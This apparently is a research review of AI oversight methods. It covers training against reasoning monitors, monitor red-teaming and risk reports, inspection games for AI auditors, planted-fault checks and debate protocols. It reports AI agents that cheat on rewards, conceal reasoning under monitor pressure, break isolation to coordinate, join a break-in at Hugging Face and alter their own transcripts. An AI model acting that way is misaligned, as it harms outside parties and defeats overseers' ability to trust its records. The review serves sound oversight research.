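Training can also change the reasoning when no one grades it. The same review cites experiments in which rewards for the output alone also changed the reasoning, and notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any bad habits. When Anwar and colleagues used a length penalty to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, its monitorability on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their repair method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.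 Another AI model assigned these scores, so they could reflect that model's blind spots.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks less harmful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study covering many frontier models, found that such training did not materially reduce monitorability even at the largest current scale, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This is compatible with the findings of Baker and colleagues, who put the monitor's verdict into the reward. Together, the results suggest that the danger depends on what the reward covers and how long training continues, though no one has published a threshold at which frontier models start to conceal things.

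### Should developers train on the alarms?

The argument for training against the monitor is that if a model is rewarded for cheating and the developer only records the alarms, training keeps strengthening the cheating. In the example with 100 attempts, the penalty halved the cheating. A developer who mainly wants good work might accept that, especially if the remaining cheats do little damage. Baker and colleagues' early results support a limited version of this argument, since modest training against the monitor improved both conduct and ability.

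It may also be possible to limit the side effects. In earlier work, Anwar and colleagues added their reward for informative reasoning while training against a monitor, to prevent both cheating and concealment. They report that previous attempts at a more obvious method, rewarding the model directly whenever a monitor predicts its behaviour correctly, brought limited and inconsistent gains, possibly because a right-or-wrong signal carries little information about how the model's reasoning should change.

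The case against training a model against its monitor is that the developer loses a way to check the model's reasoning when it is most needed. Baker and colleagues found it hard to tell when reasoning had stopped being trustworthy, so a developer can't simply stop training just before that point. They proposed that developers accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some of the improvement in conduct to keep the reasoning readable. This trade may be worthwhile because readable reasoning can also reveal problems that the developer didn't know to look for or penalise.

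Much therefore depends on whether the developer has another measure of cheating, one that training has not affected. Hidden tests provide one for code, but not for what an agent does in an email account. Using a second monitor only for measurement may help, although Zhou's experiments on judges suggest that a model trained to convince one judge often convinces others. A check that uses a different kind of evidence might be harder to fool. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear signal in models' internal activity that accompanies cheating, and probes (small detectors trained on that activity) that pick it up in real time. If a developer also penalized the model for cheating the probe detected, training would begin to favor cheating that the probe misses.

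Fixing the cause of an alarm is often better than ignoring the alarm or penalising the behaviour that triggered it. If the monitor shows that a model cheats mostly on tasks with broken tests, for example, the developer can fix the tests. Honest work then earns the reward, so the model has less to gain from cheating, whether or not the monitor would catch it.

### What developers and evaluators report

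OpenAI describes its monitors mainly as tools for measurement and response. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment as one of three sources of evidence about a model, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct. OpenAI wrote in its October account of its layered system that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That account has a separate section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to conceal or evade. Outside testers reported several gaps in an earlier version of the system in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

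A gap in a monitoring system shows what an agent could do unnoticed, but it is little evidence that any agent has a reason to try. The tests that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose for outside evaluators partly separate capability from incentives. One checks whether monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents, another whether they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and a third whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Evaluators can check the first two by inspecting the system and trying it out. The third depends partly on the monitor's own incentives, which matter more when the monitor is a version of the model it watches.

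Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a similar division to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or conduct at odds with what their developers intended. On capability, it claims that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. On motives, it claims that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. Other claims concern safeguards, including monitoring. Anthropic considers these "likely" to prevent a catastrophe when the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so when it is pervasive and unknown, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

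METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

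These conclusions come from a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusions changed. The reassurance rests on the models' limited capability, so it could stop holding as they improve, even if their incentives stay the same.

### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face gives more direct evidence about incentives. It began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness did not allow a break-in.

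*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to communicate through a shared message board, often after receiving an impossible task. About 1,200 agents took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers.

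Within hours, some of the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, so the agents had little need to steal them. But they believed that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the data improperly, so they did not simply submit the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers would have passed. The agents' belief in an AI overseer kept them from the simplest form of cheating, and they spent most of their shared effort looking for ways around the scoring instead.

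The impossible tasks made this worse. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and the scorer detects a share *d* of cheats and fails them. Cheating then scores 1 − *d* on average. An honest report that the task can't be done scores 0, so cheating scores higher unless detection is perfect, in which case the two tie. If the scorer gave 0.2 for a correct report that a task was impossible, honesty would score higher once detection exceeded 80%. A better monitor therefore helps much more when honest work can also earn some reward.

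This calculation doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done that, and the investigation does not establish what motivated these agents.

Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They also altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Whatever the agents' reasons, such changes could mislead any monitor that relies on transcripts.

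The investigators can't confidently attribute the cheating to the impossible tasks without knowing how agents with solvable tasks behaved under the same conditions. They analyzed only agents that used the message board, a small fraction of those launched, so they can't make a fair comparison. They also didn't examine earlier incidents during training, so it remains unclear which past rewards led these models to pursue a score so persistently.

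## What keeps an AI auditor checking?

The judges and monitors in the experiments so far looked at everything they received, but an auditor can choose not to check. If checking takes effort, the auditor has less reason to do it as the overseen model's behavior improves. A principal therefore needs the auditor to have a reason to keep checking after the model has improved.

### From criminals to inspectors

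Economists first met this problem when they studied crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated an offence as a gamble that a person takes when the gain exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. On this view, a state can spend less on police if it raises fines. If a tax dodge brings in £100, a 20% chance of a £600 fine should deter it, and so should a 10% chance of a £1,200 fine.

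That reasoning assumes the state sets the chance of getting caught, but that chance also depends on inspectors, who respond to incentives too. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying enforcers enough that a bribe is not worth the risk of losing the job. An inspector who takes no bribes may still not bother to inspect.

Inspection games model both the inspector and the party being inspected. In an early one, which Melvin Dresher devised for arms-control agreements in 1962, an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer period. The other side can count the visits and chooses when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to repeated violations, such as diverting nuclear material a little at a time.

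A simpler version fits an AI auditor better. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a game in which a citizen gains *g* from a crime and loses *p* if an inspector is watching. An inspector loses *k* by inspecting and gains *r* by catching a criminal. If all citizens obey the law, inspectors do better not to inspect, but then citizens do better to commit crimes. If all citizens break the law, inspectors do better to inspect, but then citizens do better to obey. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which citizens commit crimes at random at the rate *k*/*r* and inspectors inspect at random at the rate *g*/*p*. The crime rate therefore doesn't depend on the penalty, which researchers call the paradox of penalties.

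### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply this game to training. One model, the solver, produces an answer, and the auditor decides whether to send it for a fuller examination, such as a debate or a ruling by a trusted judge. In the basic version, the examination always reveals the truth. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Solver's reward if an audit clears its answer, or if there is no audit | 1 |
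| *M* | Solver's reward if an audit finds misconduct | 0 |
| *D* | Penalty gap, *A* − *M* | 1 |
| *G* | Solver's extra gain from misconduct | 0.4 |
| *C* | Auditor's reward for catching misconduct | 1 |
| *K* | Auditor's cost for each audit | 0.2 |
| *F* | Auditor's further cost for auditing a good answer (a false alarm) | 0.6 |

The gain *G* comes from other parts of training. For example, human raters may have rewarded bluffing by preferring confident answers to admissions of ignorance.

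Let *x* be the probability that the solver behaves well and *y* the probability that the auditor audits. A solver that behaves well always receives *A*. One that misbehaves gains *G* but loses *D* whenever there is an audit, so on average it comes out ahead by *G* − *yD*. It has no reason to prefer either course when this equals zero:

y = G / D

An auditor that does nothing receives 0. An audit earns *C* if the answer is bad, costs *F* if it is good, and costs *K* either way, so its average payoff is (1 − *x*)*C* − *xF* − *K*. Setting this to zero gives:

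x = (C − K) / (C + F)

With the values in the table, the auditor audits 0.4/1 = 40% of answers, and the solver behaves well 0.8/1.6 = 50% of the time. The next table shows the new equilibrium after the principal changes one reward. The last column is the share of answers that are bad multiplied by the share that are not audited.

| Change | Good conduct | Answers audited | Bad answers that get through |
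|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 2 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 69% | 40% | 18% |
| False alarm cost halved to 0.3 | 62% | 40% | 23% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.1 | 56% | 40% | 26% |

Doubling the penalty gap improves conduct at first, because misconduct isn't worth the risk while the auditor still checks 40% of answers. But the auditor then finds less to catch and cuts back until it checks only 20% of answers, at which point misconduct is worth trying again. The rate of misconduct returns to 50%, the only level at which the auditor has no reason to audit more or less. The harsher penalty has led the auditor to check fewer answers, so more bad ones get through than before.

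Doubling the reward for catching misconduct works because the auditor can then break even while finding less of it, so the auditor doesn't cut back until good conduct reaches 69%. Auditing returns to its original 40% because each side's rewards determine how the other side behaves, and the solver's rewards haven't changed.

Getting close to perfect conduct this way takes a large catch reward (15.4 to reach 95%), which creates a different problem when audits are noisy. Suppose that 10% of audits end in a bad verdict even when the solver always tries to behave, because the solver or the judge makes honest mistakes. By the formula Agarwal and colleagues derive for this case, any catch reward above 7.4 then makes it worthwhile for the auditor to audit every answer. With a large enough penalty the solver does behave, but the principal pays for an audit of every answer, which the auditor was supposed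 to make unnecessary.

People follow the theory only partly. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, higher punishments led inspectors to inspect less, as the formula predicts. But offenders responded to the punishments more than the equilibrium predicts.

### Why training may never settle

Training doesn't move the two models toward the equilibrium. Suppose the solver behaves well 70% of the time and the auditor audits half of all answers. An audit then lowers the auditor's reward by 0.32 on average, so training makes audits rarer. The solver keeps improving until auditing falls below 40%, then gets worse. Once it behaves well less than 50% of the time, audits raise the auditor's reward on average again. Auditing then increases, which eventually improves the solver's conduct, and the cycle repeats.

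Ishikawa and Fontanari model such cycles with equations for two large populations whose members copy strategies that work for others. The rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium indefinitely. The average crime rate over a full cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so a harsher penalty still does not lower the average, and it can widen the swings. In their example, crime can peak at nearly 100% when the penalty is very large.

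Penalties regain some effect when the populations are small enough for chance to matter. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, one of the strategies eventually died out and could not return, because nobody can copy a strategy that no one uses. Very large penalties usually eliminated crime, because the cycle brings crime so close to zero that a small chance fluctuation can end it. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also worked well, and those in between did worst.

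These results concern a population of citizens, so they may not carry over in detail to two neural networks in training. But reinforcement learning also cannot strengthen a behaviour that a model no longer produces, and auditing can disappear this way as easily as misconduct can.

The principal would most like a solver that always behaves and an auditor that rarely has to check. That is not an equilibrium, so no fixed set of these rewards will keep the pair in that state. Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training instead. Because models learn gradually, a principal who keeps adjusting the rewards might keep the pair close to it, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

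### A coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model that writes code. The solver either wrote a Python program for a given problem or declined to answer. The auditor saw the problem and the program, then either wrote one test that should fail if the program had a bug or declined. Trusted tests showed whether the program worked.

In each of 80 rounds, the solver trained for 75 steps and then the auditor trained for 75. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight lists of rewards. After the round, it scored the two models together by the principal's values: 1 for a correct program left alone, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a needless flag and −1 for a missed bug. The controller favoured lists that had recently led to high scores but kept trying the others.

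Before training, 61.9% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were wrong programs. After training with changing rewards, 28.6% were. The share stayed near 60% in two runs that each kept one reward list throughout (60.8% with simple right-or-wrong rewards and 59.8% with the default list), and it was 62.2% when only the solver was trained. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest questions, the solver trained with changing rewards wrote wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

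Most of this improvement seems to come from declining to answer. When the experimenters forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model. But it had learned which problems to avoid, since it failed 99% of those it would have declined. On the first set of problems, it failed 58% overall and 86% of those it would have declined. A principal who mainly fears wrong code would be pleased, but the solver solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. By the principal's own values, the pair scored lower on LiveCodeBench than the untrained models did.

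In the run with the default list, which used fixed rewards, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so the auditor had too little reason to inspect. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong at the end of the run.

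The list of rewards may itself be another reason. It gave the auditor 1 point for catching a bug and no penalty for staying silent about one, but deducted 0.15 for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. An auditor that often writes poor tests therefore scores best by staying silent, even when most programs are broken. Training would then struggle to bring testing back, because if only 0.3% of outputs contain a test, about 41 in 42 groups of eight outputs contain no test to reinforce.

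The experiment gives weaker evidence that choosing rewards well helps. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once. Over the 80 rounds, the controller used every list between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of the lists' value ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28. It was almost rotating through them, so the variety may have helped more than the choices. Comparing the controller with a run that picked lists at random would show how much its choices added.

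The auditor also contributed less than the solver. The experimenters paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the successful run. The untrained pair scored −0.053 on the principal's values. Substituting the final solver raised this to 0.176, while substituting the final auditor raised it to 0.085. On average, auditors from round 22 did slightly better than those from the last round.

### Taking the decision away from the auditor

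The penalty paradox depends on the auditor being free to cut back on auditing. *Audit Games* (2013) studies a defender, such as a hospital checking who has opened patients' records, that commits to an inspection plan employees can learn. The defender does better this way than in any equilibrium without commitment. In the worked example, a principal who commits to auditing 41% of answers makes misconduct a losing bet, so the solver always behaves. Doubling the penalty gap would let the principal audit only 21%, so larger penalties can again replace some auditing, as in Becker's trade between fines and police.

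An auditor trained on the rewards in the example would not keep to such a plan. If the solver always behaves, every audit lowers the auditor's reward by 0.8 and catches nothing. The commitment has to come from something the auditor's training can't change, such as an ordinary program that randomly picks which answers to audit.

Agarwal and colleagues outline a scheme of this kind, though they have not tested it. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the unflagged ones, say 5%. Neither model can tell in advance which answers the program will pick. If the judge finds a fault that the auditor passed, both models can lose reward. But a random share of 5% is weak protection by itself. If the auditor never flags anything and the judge is always right, the penalty gap must exceed 0.4/0.05 = 8 to deter the solver. The principal also learns slowly how much bad work gets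 through, because each randomly reviewed answer represents 20 unflagged ones in the estimate.

A program can ensure that an auditor receives an answer and returns a report, but not that it reads the answer carefully. The number of bad answers the auditor catches doesn't show how carefully it reads, either. Buechel and Muehlheusser make this point about monitors in general in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*. Ten catches in every 100 answers could mean that half the answers are bad and the auditor catches a fifth of them, or that one in eight is bad and it catches four-fifths.

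One remedy is to recheck some of the auditor's work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a large real-world trial that included this, at industrial plants in India that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a random sample of their reports. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. The experimenters made all three changes together, so the trial can't show how much the rechecking achieved alone.

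### Planting violations

Rechecking an auditor's work requires someone who can tell whether the auditor was right, and a principal who planted the fault already knows it is there. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, showed that planted faults can give a monitor a reason both to look and to report honestly, even when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw.

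An earlier draft, Rahman (2010), explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for mismatches, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

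Rahman also works out the payments. Suppose checking takes the monitor 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale as the payments, and the principal plants a fault in 5% of cases. The principal pays 20 for reporting a planted fault and about 1.05 for correctly reporting none. A monitor that never checks earns 1 on average, whether it always reports a fault or never does. One that checks earns 2 on average, which leaves 1 after subtracting its effort, so it does as well as one that never checks. Slightly higher payments make checking the better choice. The payment for finding a planted fault has to be larger when planted faults are rarer.

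Airport authorities test baggage inspectors by superimposing images of bombs on their screens, and companies that pay people online to label pictures mix in some whose labels they already know. A developer could test an AI auditor in the same way, by inserting a bug into a working program and rewarding the auditor for finding it. Inserting the bug after the program is written is safer than asking the audited AI to write bad code, which might teach it to do so at other times.

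For this to work with an AI auditor, the developer needs some programs known to be sound as well as those with planted bugs. Ann can assume that the till is right on nights when she takes nothing, but a program may contain a bug that nobody planted. If the developer treated every program without a planted bug as correct, an auditor that found a real bug in one would lose its reward for a correct report. The developer should therefore leave uncertain programs out of the auditor's reward or have a judge review them.

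The planted faults must also resemble real ones. If an auditor can recognise them, it can check those cases carefully, approve the rest without checking, and still score perfectly on the tests. Rahman's scheme has the same weakness if the worker tells the monitor which faults the principal requested.

There must also be enough planted faults. With the rewards in the worked example, auditing is worthwhile for the auditor only when at least half of the answers are bad. If the solver never gives a bad answer, half of the answers the auditor sees would have to be planted. Raising the reward for a catch to 15.4 would cut that share to 5%, but large rewards may not work as intended in training. The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues used divides rewards by their spread, so multiplying every reward for a planted case by 20 would have no effect. The developer would have to plant faults more often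 or use a different algorithm.

Planted faults can also spoil useful work, as when Rahman's principal asks a worker to shirk. Rahman suggests planting something harmless instead, such as asking the worker to change the colour of his socks. A developer could likewise hide a harmless marker in a program and reward the auditor for reporting it. Reporting the marker would show that the auditor had read the program, though an auditor could learn to find every marker and still miss the bugs.

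## When does debate make honesty the winning strategy?

A principal who plants a fault already knows what the auditor should report, but debate is for questions the principal can't answer. Two models argue against each other, so that each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a zero-sum game in which two models state their answers and take turns making short statements before a judge picks the winner. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, just as a novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model trained only to win should learn to tell the truth, since any lie gives its opponent something easy to attack. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as empirical and thought it might hold in some settings and fail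 in others. Theorists have since looked for debate rules that make it provably true.

### A false total

In this literature, the debater who makes a claim is usually called Alice and the one who challenges it Bob. Suppose Alice claims that the 1,024 numbers in a ledger add up to 50,007, but the true total is 50,000. The judge has no time to add them up. The rules require Alice to state a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 50,007. At least one of these totals must be false, because two true totals would add up to 50,000.

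Bob picks a half whose total is false, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. The disputed part of the list shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one number is left. Alice has committed to a false value for that number, so she loses when the judge looks it up in the ledger. In total, the judge has done ten small additions and read one entry.

If Alice had started with the true total, she could have given true totals at every split and won whichever halves Bob chose. Honesty is therefore her best strategy, provided Bob can tell which half has a false total. To check, he may have to add up 512 numbers in the first round, 256 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,023. If he guessed every time and Alice had hidden her error in a single number, he would have one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

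Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the primes below a very large limit. The judge sees only one branch of the argument, but a strong opponent would have chosen another branch if that one had been easier to win.

### What the theorems prove

Good debate rules need two properties. **Completeness** means that when a claim is true, an honest Alice can convince the judge, whatever Bob does. **Soundness** means that when a claim is false, an honest Bob can stop the judge from accepting it, whatever Alice does. The rules need both because a judge could satisfy completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

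The ledger game has both properties with certainty, but a weaker guarantee can be enough. If the honest side has only a 60% chance of winning each debate, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates will be right about 98% of the time.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, gives a way to measure how much debate extends what a judge can do. A judge working alone can solve the problems in a class called P, for which the time needed grows manageably with the size of the problem. If a model proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can also handle the class NP, which includes large sudoku puzzles. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with enough turns extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play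 in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Every problem in PSPACE can be restated as whether one player has a move such that, for every reply by the other, the first has another move, and so on until the first player wins, and two debaters can play out this game by taking turns.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. A million steps would take about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob named, one gives its result and two give its inputs.

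These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge always answers the small final question correctly. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. A real Bob might be sure that a total is false but unable to say which half contains the error.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in debates between people in *Debate update*. They had debaters argue about physics problems in front of human judges, and repeatedly changed the rules to block dishonest tactics. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Researchers call this an **obfuscated argument**.

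A version of their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have a factor between 2 and its square root, but no publicly known method can find that factor in a practical amount of time. A dishonest Alice says the number is prime. She splits that range at some point X and claims that neither part contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found the factor.

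Alice can do something similar in other subjects. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob may not know which. She defends each by splitting it the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there would be 1,024 small claims, only one of them false, and Bob's chance of finding it by guessing would again be one in 1,024.

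The judge cannot side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will turn out to be right. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, since Bob could explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

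This breaks the early protocols because they require Bob to point to the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely only on arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. That excludes much of what experts know. A physicist with long experience of similar problems may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write a proof that a layperson could check.

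### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. Because Bob can check the steps one at a time, he no longer gets lost. In the RSA example, Alice would never finish writing her argument because it would have to include a check of every possible factor.

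Doubly-efficient debate is named for limiting the work of both the honest debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The honest strategies also don't depend on the opponent. The theorem assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what a human would say about each step.

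People often disagree about such steps, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because she estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob thinks this estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks the raters. Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her estimate.

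This version works only if small errors in the estimates cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and the number of human judgements grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol lead to about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, but the amount of human effort may still be large even if it is constant.

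The main restriction is that the full argument must be short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach a conclusion in a few steps that only it can follow, while the version a human could judge is too long for it to produce. Judges would then need a protocol that explores only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

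### Putting probabilities on the claims

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob a way to win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the current version, which corrects an error in the one they released in 2025. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small reward that depends on how well his estimate agrees with her answer.
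2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true.
3. If Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one, Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of the inconsistency and loses if she got it wrong.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is too confident or not confident enough. The debate continues with that sub-claim.
5. At the bottom, the judge compares Bob's last estimate with a human judgement. Alice gains or loses according to the size and direction of his error.

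Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's, and hiding a flaw no longer benefits her. Suppose a single layer has eight sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which one. Bob gives each a 7/8 chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low. Seven times out of eight the sub-claim is true and she gains 1/8, but one time in eight it is false and she loses 7/8, so on average she gains nothing. If all eight were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 1/8 every time.

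Measuring the size of a debater's error matters because win-or-lose scoring can reward false confidence. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. In 98 debates out of 100, a debater who says 99.99% would beat an honest one who says 98%.

An honest Alice must be able to answer all her sub-claims correctly. Bob only has to produce estimates that Alice can't reliably improve on, which takes moderately more computation than Alice uses if each claim splits into only a few parts. The bound on his computation includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 10.7 billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's estimates using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical method for finding him.

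Alice's argument must also be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a small probability *ε* of changing, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, for some modest number *ρ*. Otherwise a dishonest Bob could deny a true conclusion by slightly lowering his estimates for many sub-claims, and Alice would gain almost nothing by exposing any one of them. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses on average and the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false claims through. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because one bad step can ruin them. The paper suggests that debaters could instead prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

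### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. Both sides have agreed beforehand how these answers combine into a conclusion, for example by majority vote. Bob then calculates how easily errors in Alice's answers could overturn the conclusion. If this sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and the process repeats on that sub-claim, until the debate reaches a single claim at the bottom, which the judge checks.

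Suppose Alice says that most of 90 published papers support her claim, and that the exact number is 60. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 45 papers support her claim, so at least 15 of her 60 do not. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a 15/60 = 1/4 chance of choosing a false sub-claim. The sensitivity, again written *ρ*, is the inverse of that chance, 4. Sensitivity is mathematically equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

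When sub-claims combine in more complicated ways, Bob finds *ρ* by solving an optimisation problem, whose solution also determines how often he picks each sub-claim. In general, each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. *ρ* is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, each of the 60 papers has a weight of 1/15, so *ρ* is 4.

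A lie has to survive every layer of the debate, so with *d* layers Bob catches it with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. The table shows this bound for three layers, assuming Alice's argument has the same form at each one.

| Alice's argument at each layer | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 of 90 papers support the claim | 27 | 2.7 | 1 in 19 | 56 |
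| 60 of 90 papers support the claim | 15 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 90 papers support the claim | 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| All 90 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 90 | 1 in 729,000 | about 2.2 million |

Checking every claim at the bottom would take 90³, or 729,000, human judgements. Each debate takes one judgement, so sampling saves a great deal of work in the first three cases and none in the last. An honest Alice never loses a debate under these rules, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. This requires her to find an argument that stays within the limit and to answer every sub-claim correctly. If the limit were 4, she would lose with a bare majority of 50 papers even if all 50 supported her.

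Li and colleagues also proved that this number of judgements is close to the minimum. Any protocol that can only put questions to human judges, without knowing how they reach their answers, needs on the order of *ρᵈ* judgements to find a flaw reliably. Problems with more structure can avoid this limit. For example, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols that need only one prover and no opponent when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgement seems unlikely to follow such a pattern.

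### Why a dominant strategy is a stronger guarantee

In the sensitivity protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one debater, Alice, commits to a strategy and the other, Bob, then chooses the best reply to it. For each dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a reply that can keep her reward low, but different strategies may require different replies.

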